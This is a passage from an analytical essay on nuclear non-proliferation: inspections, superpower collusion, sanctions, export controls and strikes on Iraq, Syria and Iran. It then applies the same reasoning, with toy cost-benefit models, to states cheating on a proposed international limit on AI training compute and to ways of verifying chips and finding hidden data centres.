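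An earlier conference paper, Kaplow (2014), adds that the record should matter most to states whose own security depends on whether others comply. Japan has good reason to care whether South Korea builds a bomb, but cheating by Libya would not affect Fiji's security. Most countries have few rivals whose nuclear plans would change their own, which may be why the thirteen country studies that Potter describes found so little sign of one country's bomb leading another country to build one.

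The statistical evidence doesn't settle whether governments respond to the treaty's record, because a calm world could explain both fewer violations and less interest in seeking a bomb. Japan's internal debates are better evidence, because they show what officials thought other states would do. But Japan was also under the American nuclear umbrella, so the treaty's record can't be the only reason for its restraint.

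### What inspections add to alliances

An alliance can protect a country against a rival's bomb, but it doesn't reveal whether the rival is building one. Inspections may provide that information.

Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to a state if its neighbour is secretly building one, and 30 if it isn't. The expected cost of a programme is 50, as before, and the state has no ally. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its neighbour is cheating, a bomb is worth

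0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58

so it builds. Now inspectors visit the neighbour and find nothing. If they would have caught a cheat 90 per cent of the time, and never accuse an honest state, a clean report cuts the chance that the neighbour is cheating to

(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 6 per cent

The bomb is now worth about 34, so the state does not build it. If inspections were weaker and caught a cheat only 30 per cent of the time, a clean report would leave the chance of cheating at 32 per cent. The bomb would still be worth about 52, and the state would build it. After Iraq, neighbours had good reason to think that inspections without the Additional Protocol were closer to the weaker kind.

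An alliance could have the same effect. Without inspections, a protector that supplied 14 per cent of the bomb's value would reduce the bomb's worth from 58 to 50. With the weak inspections, 5 per cent would be enough.

Inspections can also reassure countries that share a protector but distrust each other. Neither Japan nor South Korea has promised to defend the other, and American protection gives South Korea no direct way to know what Japan does with its plutonium. IAEA inspectors measure that plutonium and report what they find.

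The treaty and its inspections can also help the protector. An ally will find it harder to dismiss an inspector's report as a pretext than the protector's own intelligence, and other governments can read the report too. Washington could then demand that an ally stop its weapons work because the ally had broken a promise to nearly every country, not only because Washington objected.

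## Sanctions, military force and cooperation between the great powers

IAEA inspectors report what they find but cannot punish a state. If the agency's board decides that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a response. Some scholars therefore think the NPT has held because powerful states chose to enforce it, using sanctions, limits on nuclear exports and occasionally bombing.

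It isn't obvious why the United States and the Soviet Union would have cooperated on non-proliferation. They opposed each other almost everywhere during the Cold War, and each could have weakened the other by arming its own allies with nuclear weapons.

### Why two enemies enforced the same treaty

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain the cooperation with a game-theoretic model, which works out each side's best choice given what the other side does. In the model, most non-nuclear states prefer a world with few nuclear-armed states, so they will forgo a bomb if they expect others to do the same. A few "spoilers" want one whatever others do. If nobody stops the spoilers, the other states lose their reason for holding back.

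In the model, only a superpower can stop a spoiler, and doing so takes a lot of resources. The superpowers have enough to do it because most states comply without being forced. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, makes a related point about using private deals to save resources. Suppose 100 states would join for a benefit worth 1 and ten more would need 10. Offering every state 10 would require benefits worth 1,100. A treaty that offers every state 1, with private deals that bring the ten difficult states up to 10, would require benefits worth 200.

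Each superpower also had a reason to restrain its clients, the smaller states that depended on it. France and China became more troublesome allies as they acquired nuclear weapons. But a client's bomb would also threaten the other superpower, so each was tempted to let its clients arm while its rival restrained theirs. Each therefore needed the other to control its own clients and to refuse help to any state under pressure to stop developing nuclear weapons.

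A toy example, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, shows the problem. Suppose each superpower has one client that wants a bomb. If the client gets one, its patron's payoff rises by a small net amount, g = 1, and the rival's falls by h = 6. Restraining the client lowers the patron's payoff by e = 2. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | Soviet Union restrains its client | Soviet Union lets its client arm |
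|---|---|---|
| United States restrains its client | −2, −2 | −8, +1 |
| United States lets its client arm | +1, −8 | −5, −5 |

Whatever the other does, each superpower does better by letting its client arm. But if both do so, they end up with −5 instead of −2. They can escape this trap if they face the same choice again and again, and if each will stop restraining its clients for good once the other cheats. Cheating then gains 3 now but loses 3 in every later round. Let w be the weight a superpower puts on the next round compared with the present one. Restraint pays if

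w ≥ (g + e) / h

which here is 3/6, or one half.

In the 1950s each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons, and a large enough gain, g, would break the deal. If g had been 5, the right side of the formula would have been 7/6, and no amount of patience would have been enough. A large number of spoilers could have the same effect by raising e. The deal would also fail if a superpower thought the rival's client was harmless, which lowers h, or if it expected a war soon and cared little about later rounds. The deal also requires each superpower to be able to tell whether the other is cheating.

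### How well the history fits

Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke it. They found support for the model and concluded that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholarly reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that troublesome allies were not the main reason the superpowers changed course. In his account, once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, both governments wanted to stabilise Europe, which meant keeping nuclear weapons away from West Germany. Nuti also finds an error in Coe and Vaynman's data, which count Italy as an early supporter of the NPT. Italy fought hard against the treaty and ratified it only in 1975.

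Nuti's account mostly changes the reason for the collusion rather than disproving that it happened. In the terms of the toy example, a West German bomb would have had a very high h for Moscow. A Soviet diplomat at the UN warned that it would raise the danger of a third world war, but said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. By then West Germany had signed the NPT, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

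The United States also made exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told China's leaders that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". When the United States could not stop Israel, South Africa or Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, it pressed them not to test a weapon or announce that they had one, which limited the damage to the treaty.

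The superpowers therefore seem to have colluded, but selectively. Their collusion worked best where a new nuclear power could have drawn them into war with each other, and they often had alliances in those places too. The United States could threaten to stop protecting West Germany, and the Soviet Union, West Germany's enemy, also wanted it to remain without nuclear weapons. Historians can't easily say how much each contributed to West Germany's restraint.

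### Why the treaty survived the Soviet collapse

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the NPT gained members, inspections became stricter, and in 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent. This suggests that the treaty did not depend on two superpowers policing their clients, because losing one of them should then have weakened it.

In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) reply that one dominant power enforces non-proliferation better than two rivals do. During the Cold War, a state under American pressure could threaten to move closer to Moscow, and Washington overlooked some nuclear programmes because it needed help against the Soviet Union. After 1991, those states had no rival power to turn to. The United States also had a stronger motive to stop proliferation, because nuclear weapons were among the few things that could let a much weaker country resist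 it.

Craig and colleagues' main evidence is the 1995 conference in New York, where the parties could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Many non-nuclear states wanted to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament, which would have given them some leverage over the nuclear powers. In Craig and colleagues' account, the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority by pressuring states and dividing its opponents.

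The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states got a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these was a condition of the extension.

American pressure may not have been the only reason countries supported extending the treaty indefinitely. More than 100 sponsored the proposal, though some may have done so only because the United States pressed them, so the number doesn't show how many would have chosen it freely. But many had their own interest in keeping their neighbours bound by the treaty, and a country that feared a neighbour's bomb had good reason to want the treaty made permanent even if it resented the terms.

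Another reply is that the existing rules helped limit the consequences of the Soviet collapse. *Structure amid change* (2026) argues that the NPT and the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow shaped the settlement that followed. Russia took the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear-weapon state, and no other successor state kept nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States both wanted this outcome, so their shared interest had lasted beyond the Cold War.

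That shared interest now looks weaker. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, judged that the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China were very poor. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation would still suit all three countries, but finds that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. American dominance is fading as well. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the United States to find non-proliferation deals harder to make and uphold, and to have to "pay more" for them.

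### Why the sanctions people notice usually fail

The United States can sometimes punish a state without another great power's help. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws cutting off economic and military aid to countries that traded in equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium without accepting certain safeguards. In 1978 it made most American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards covering all of the recipient country's nuclear activities. Presidents could waive some of these penalties, but a government considering a bomb now had a public warning of what it might lose.

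*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that these threats worked mainly on states that never started a programme. A government that depends on American trade, aid or protection has a lot to lose (a high S in the earlier inequality), so it holds back. An isolated government has less to lose and may go ahead. The United States therefore ends up imposing sanctions on the governments least likely to give in.

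For example, suppose ten states are tempted to build a bomb and eight of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions stops those eight. The other two start programmes, suffer sanctions and carry on. Counting only the sanctions imposed creates another selection effect, because it shows two failures in two attempts and leaves out the eight states that the threat stopped.

Miller tested the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of his research, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. The laws were public acts of Congress, which helps to answer Lanoszka's objection that other governments could not have learned from the quiet American campaigns in South Korea and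 Taiwan.

But the decline in new programmes may have had other causes, since NPT membership was growing and nuclear suppliers were becoming more careful over the same period. Many of the countries that depended most on the United States were also under its nuclear umbrella, so they may have held back because they felt protected. Miller's argument is easier to distinguish from that explanation in countries that relied on American money or technology but had no American security guarantee.

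Sanctions have sometimes slowed or stopped a programme already under way. Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* examines American policy towards Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. Taiwan gave up its programme, but Pakistan and France built a bomb. Iran traded little with the United States, so further American sanctions alone could do little harm. Pressure increased greatly after the Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006, with Russian and Chinese votes, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015.

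### Rewarding a state that stops

A threat of sanctions also has to come with a credible promise not to impose them on a state that complies. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has badly damaged the credibility of this promise. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal and restored sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

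A small change to the inequality shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that a state will suffer the penalty even if it has no programme. The threat then deters it only by the difference between d and p, and it builds if

V(1 − a) > C + (d − p)S

With C = 20, d = 0.5 and S = 60, the expected cost is 50 if innocent states are safe. If p is 0.3, the cost falls to 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32. A protector would then have to supply 68 per cent of the bomb's value to stop the state, instead of 50 per cent.

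Miller suggests consulting Congress more closely, so that a later administration is less likely to abandon a deal, and making sure sanctions relief arrives quickly. He also thinks Washington may sometimes have to put a nuclear agreement ahead of its other disputes with a country. This is a difficult choice because that country's government may be arming militias or imprisoning its opponents, and lifting sanctions gives it more money.

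### Controlling what suppliers sell

Sanctions raise the penalty for seeking a bomb, while export controls make it harder and more expensive to build one. India's 1974 test showed why suppliers needed export controls, because the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. At the time, France and West Germany were preparing to sell other countries plants that could produce material for weapons.

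The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on export rules, including safeguards on what they sold and restraint in selling the most sensitive equipment. The group has since grown to 48 members. In 1992 it agreed that buyers without nuclear-weapon status should accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just the items they bought.

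The Soviet Union supported the group early on. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses research that identifies France as the main holdout and quotes Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, calling the Western European allies the "most troublesome". Despite American pressure, West Germany never formally cancelled a large nuclear deal with Brazil, but the two countries did not carry out most of it.

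In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Eliza Gheorghe (2019) explains this with the economics of selling reactors. Each supplier fears losing customers to its competitors, so a buyer can play them off against one another for a lower price or weaker safeguards. Only the great powers are strong enough to stop this. They do it best when one of them dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry also makes it harder, because a great power may use nuclear exports to win over other countries. The United States, for example, offered Romania nuclear technology to encourage its independence from Moscow.

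Gheorghe's count of new nuclear-armed states fits the theory:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | Two, with better relations | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | One in 24 years |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which could be expected to block its own programme, and the later periods have only three cases in total. Stronger norms or wider NPT membership would produce the same decline. Gheorghe also expects proliferation to increase as the world moves away from American dominance. No new country has acquired a bomb since 2014, but a programme can take longer than the time that has passed since then.

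Export controls become less effective as technology spreads. Pakistan and North Korea both used smuggling networks to get around them. The nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp argues that many countries could now build basic enrichment centrifuges themselves, so controlling supply can delay a weapons program but can't replace a government's decision not to build weapons. The rules also depend on politics. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the requirement for full safeguards, largely because it wanted India as a partner.

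### What bombing a reactor achieves

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. Iraq was a party to the NPT and the reactor was under safeguards. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that the Syrian government had built in secret with North Korean help.

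Nuti cites both strikes as evidence against Coe and Vaynman's assumption that only superpowers can stop a state from getting a bomb. The strikes show that a smaller country can destroy a reactor, but they don't show whether it can stop a determined government from getting a bomb.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's weapons effort was hesitant and poorly organised before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The strike removed one possible source of plutonium but made him more determined, and inspectors missed the secret plants for the next decade. Supporters of the strike answer that he might have wanted a bomb anyway, and that the reactor would have given him one more way to get it.

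Syria is not known to have tried again. Its reactor had taken years to build and depended on foreign help, and a civil war began in 2011. Israel therefore seems to have achieved more in Syria, though the war makes it impossible to know whether the Syrian government would have tried again in peacetime.

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied these two attacks and others on nuclear facilities, and found that a successful attack can delay a programme by destroying important equipment and making foreign suppliers more cautious. But an attacker needs to know where the important facilities are, and the target can learn to bury and scatter them.

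Timing an attack is also hard. In a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, a state watches its rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Because it sees the programme imperfectly, it may wait too long and be surprised by a finished weapon, or attack a rival that was not close to having one. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the second kind of mistake. Good inspections could therefore prevent some wars, as well as stop some states from building a bomb.

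### Iran's programme and the two wars

Exiles exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another, built inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an organised effort related to weapons design until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. Iran says it has never sought a bomb.

In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep only 300 kg of it. A year after the United States left the deal, Iran began to exceed these limits, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

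On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, striking nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

The bombing badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that it set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. The length of the delay depends largely on what happened to the highly enriched uranium, which Iran could have moved or which may be buried under the rubble.

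Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. In September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. Russia and China, which had originally voted for those sanctions, refused to recognise their return.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a much wider war that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. They struck nuclear sites as well as military and political targets. Inspectors had not regained access to the enrichment plants when the war began, and the new bombing made it even harder to establish what remained.

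Iran did not respond by leaving the NPT. Its delegation took part in the Review Conference that spring, and in August SWP still treated withdrawal as a future danger. Some Iranian politicians have called for withdrawal. Leaving would end the IAEA's legal right to inspect the country, but it would look like a decision to build a bomb and could provoke another attack.

### Enforcement, or a reason to get the bomb

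The United States and several allies describe the war as enforcing non-proliferation against a government that was seeking nuclear weapons in violation of the treaty. On this view, other governments have learned that a state that enriches uranium far beyond its civilian needs and obstructs inspectors may lose its programme and its leaders. That would raise S for any government thinking of following Iran.

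In the view of Iran and many other countries, two nuclear-armed states unlawfully attacked a state without nuclear weapons. One of the attackers, Israel, has never joined the treaty that supporters of the attack say it was enforcing. The targets included declared facilities under safeguards, where the IAEA had found no sign that Iran was diverting material. On this reading, governments have learned that Iraq, Libya and Iran were attacked even though they stopped short of building a bomb, while North Korea built one and has not been invaded.

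The comparison leaves out North Korea's artillery and its treaty with China, which protected it before it had a bomb. A country without those advantages might copy North Korea's nuclear programme and still end up like Iran, which was attacked when it was close to being able to build a weapon. The war is therefore a better argument against moving slowly and openly towards a weapon than for trying to build one.

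But the case for enforcement is also weaker than its supporters suggest, because the United States left an agreement that had kept Iran well away from the nuclear threshold. If governments conclude they may be attacked whether or not they comply, p rises with S and the threat loses much of its effect. SWP adds that the Trump administration has put domestic concerns such as oil prices ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflict, so a government might decide it can wait out American pressure.

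SWP thinks the war would fundamentally endanger the NPT only if it set off widespread proliferation, destroyed confidence in the system of controls, or led the major powers to abandon restraint in their own non-proliferation policies. Inspections may suffer sooner, because a government that declares its nuclear sites also tells potential attackers where they are. After two wars, it has more reason to hide any new site.

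## Why states might cheat on an agreement limiting AI compute

The governments that cheated on the NPT wanted a bomb, or at least the option of building one. A government might also cheat on a compute agreement to make money, and its companies would probably encourage it to.

No compute agreement exists yet. The usual idea is to limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed limit. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. To enforce any of these limits, governments would have to declare their AI chips and let inspectors check how data centres use the chips.

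Chips are comparable to plutonium and enriched uranium because inspectors can count them, while anyone can copy data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Few companies can make the best chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Baker considers this supply chain more concentrated than the one for uranium.

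Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts (MW). It cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW. But chips leave no trace like the particles scattered by uranium enrichment, which inspectors can detect some distance away.

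### What a cheat stands to gain

Nuclear weapons mainly provide security. They bring in no money, and a country can have nuclear power without them. A large data centre can be used to help plan a war, but also to design drugs, write software and serve paying customers. Companies already build such data centres for profit, so a government that wants more AI doesn't have to pay the full cost. A limit would also cost those companies money, which gives them a reason to lobby against it.

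Advanced AI might also give a country a lead over every rival. If better AI speeds up AI research, the country in front could pull further ahead. Nobody knows whether such a lead would last, but a government that believed it could would have a strong reason to cheat, or to fear that others would.

The inequality from earlier sections needs another term to cover the income. Let E be the economic value of advanced AI to a state, and s the share of that value it gets by complying. The state cheats if

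V(1 − a) + E(1 − s) > C + dS

C is now the cost of the secret AI project, d is the chance that someone detects it, and S is the penalty. As before, the numbers are invented. The security gain, V(1 − a), stays at 40 and the expected cost at 50, so the state would comply without the economic term, E. The table shows the result if E is 80.

| Share of benefits from complying (s) | Gain from cheating | Expected cost | Result |
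|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 50 | Cheats |
| 0.5 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 50 | Cheats |
| 0.9 | 40 + 8 = 48 | 50 | Complies |

The state complies only if it gets at least 87.5 per cent of the benefits. If better inspections raised the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected cost of cheating would rise from 50 to 74, and a share of 57.5 per cent would be enough. But even an ally that met all of the state's security needs (a = 1) could not stop it from cheating if it got none of the benefits (s = 0), because the economic gain of 80 would still exceed the original expected cost of 50.

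Sharing benefits has precedents. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and that the organisation enforcing the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry, partly to attract members. AI would be harder to share because the supplier could cut off access at any time. A generous offer from an unreliable supplier might still mean a low s, because s depends on how much of the benefit the state expects to keep receiving.

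But a state that cheated would have trouble selling the services of an AI system it had to keep secret. If secrecy halved what it could earn, cheating would bring in 40 instead of 80, and a share of 37.5 per cent would be enough to deter it. Secrecy would matter less to a government that wanted the system for its army or intelligence services.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses have little to do with weapons, and that it has no ingredient a few countries can withhold, as they can with plutonium. Chips come closest, but they can be smuggled, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better software reduces the need for them.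 They add that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Their point about general use is weaker against an agreement that covers only the largest training runs. A hospital could keep using the AI it already has, though it would wait longer for better AI. Supporters of a limit can also accept that control over chips is temporary, since many want the limit mainly to gain time for safety research.

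AI's value grows gradually, which may help an agreement because a small breach would bring only a small advantage. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. In June 2025 they called the concept ambiguous and unproven. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the exception is now harder to dismiss.

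Other sceptics point out that the NPT required little of the great powers, which kept their nuclear weapons. A compute agreement would have to restrain the United States and China first, because they have the most advanced AI.

Great powers have sometimes agreed to limit their own weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles and inspected each other's sites. But the United States later left that treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

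A country that is ahead may not want an agreement at all. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a leading country that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept even monitoring. But if that country thinks superintelligence could escape human control, it would see building it first as dangerous to itself too, which would lower V, perhaps below zero. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend heavily on whether governments see advanced AI mainly as a prize or as a threat to themselves.

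A state also gains more from cheating when the limit is zero. If two countries have 1,500 warheads each, 300 hidden ones change little, but if both have disarmed, 300 could let one dominate the other. Suppose a complete halt in other countries doubled the security value of advanced AI, so that V(1 − a) rose from 40 to 80. The state would then cheat even if it received 90 per cent of the benefits, because it would gain 88 and lose 50.

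An agreement doesn't have to take away the AI that countries already have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft agreement that would let companies keep running existing models but not develop better ones. A country that cheated would then still face rivals with capable AI. This reduces the reward for a small breach, but it gives less protection against one that leads to superintelligence.

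No one knows where to set the limit, either. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and on engineering that changes slowly, while the compute needed for a dangerous AI system is unknown and falls as algorithms improve. Governments could choose a cautious limit and lower it every few years, but each reduction would bring more data centres under the rules and give members another chance to refuse.

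### Checking the chips that states declare

A data centre may hold military plans, intelligence files and the designs of a company's best models. China would want to know that American intelligence agencies weren't training forbidden models, but the agencies wouldn't want Chinese inspectors near their computers.

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of inspecting chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid the design. Baker thought the preparation for AI would have to include affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a modest first inspection system that governments could strengthen later. The IAEA's safeguards began with research reactors and took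 decades to reach secret sites.

The number of inspections seems manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If a violation required removing or tampering with 10,000 of them, inspectors using the sampling rule for plutonium would need to check about 4,650 chips, chosen at random from the whole list, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. Baker assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips and estimates that inspectors would need to make between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year, depending on the size of the violation.

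Finding a chip in its place doesn't show what it has been computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describe a way to check this without letting inspectors read the data:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a "commitment" for each computation, a short code that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The operator later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together.
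3. A program there confirms that the data match the commitment and tests whether the computation obeyed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Another option is to put new equipment on the network connections between chips. The Oxford team thinks this might take as little as several months to design and install, while new features inside the chips would take years. The report concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that a few years of serious work would probably make it possible, even if algorithms improve quickly and developers spread training over many small data centres.

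Later work is also hopeful about future verification but cautious about what is possible now. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent checks. Three are technical: security features on chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these until much more research is done. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying, which need less preparation but may fail if everyone involved is loyal to the cheating state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

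Better monitoring technology may not settle disputes over secrecy. Daley warns that tools for more accurate monitoring also let the monitor infer more from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The inspected country then offers less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more demanding. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

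### Finding the ones they hide

Iraq's secret plants showed that a state can cheat even when inspectors find every declared item in its place. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to be the hardest problem for a compute agreement too, and estimate how the difficulty changes with a data centre's size.

| Size, in H100s or the equivalent | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
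| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the test did not involve governments trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

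It might also be able to get that many without anyone noticing. Of the 20.2 million chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to particular companies. They attribute another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the number with no known owner is between hundreds of thousands and millions.

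How easily a state could cheat in secret depends on the limit. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 of them would need nearly ten months to perform 10^27 operations. A thousand could perform 10^24 in about a month, in a building that satellites would probably miss. The strictest proposal would therefore be the easiest to break in secret. A looser one would be easier to enforce but would allow much more powerful AI.

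An agreement would be easier to enforce on new chips than on existing ones, because so few factories can make them that inspectors could follow each chip from production to an approved data centre. Secret factories for advanced chips are not feasible today because they would have to be so large and complex. A state that cheated would therefore have to rely on chips it had hidden before the agreement began, which would wear out and become outdated.

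### How present chip controls leak

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in data centres outside the country.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this rental market. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres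 that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the rule adds together data centres that work as one. That threshold is far below the size that satellites can reliably spot, so enforcement will depend on business records and on sellers finding out who the final customer is. A customer that hides its Chinese ownership might still avoid detection.

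The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts many American-owned companies, but exporters must still list them in their reports.

These leaks only partly show how an agreement would work. The export controls offer China almost nothing for complying, so s is close to zero, and the Chinese government has no reason to help catch smugglers. If China joined an agreement, it would at least have promised to help. But smugglers would still have buyers, and a government could ignore the smuggling while denying any part in it.

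Chinese-made chips are a bigger problem for American export controls than for an agreement. Washington can't license the output of a Chinese factory, and every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to replace foreign chips. An agreement could cover those factories if China let inspectors in. If China refused, or joined only after building up a large uncounted stock of chips, other members could not know how much compute it had.

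Efficiency gains would weaken any limit even without chip smuggling. Scher and Thiergart report that the computing power AI chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that needs a 130 MW data centre today would need about 12 MW in five years, close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. Tracking new chips would deny cheating states most of this gain.

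Better algorithms are harder to control. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a system that once took 10^27 operations to train would take about 10^24 after ten years. The loosest proposed limit would then have to become as strict as the tightest to keep blocking that system.

Scher therefore argues that an agreement would have to restrict some AI research as well as chips. Research limits would be difficult to police because about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s to develop, and no known method could find every group of chips that small. Some of the most important advances do need large experiments, which are easier to detect.

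Scher guesses informally that making such research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. That would slow the fall in the compute needed, but the guess depends on people believing they would be caught. It may also become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because a government can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, and rewards for whistleblowers can't tempt the copies.

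## Whether a compute agreement would need security alliances

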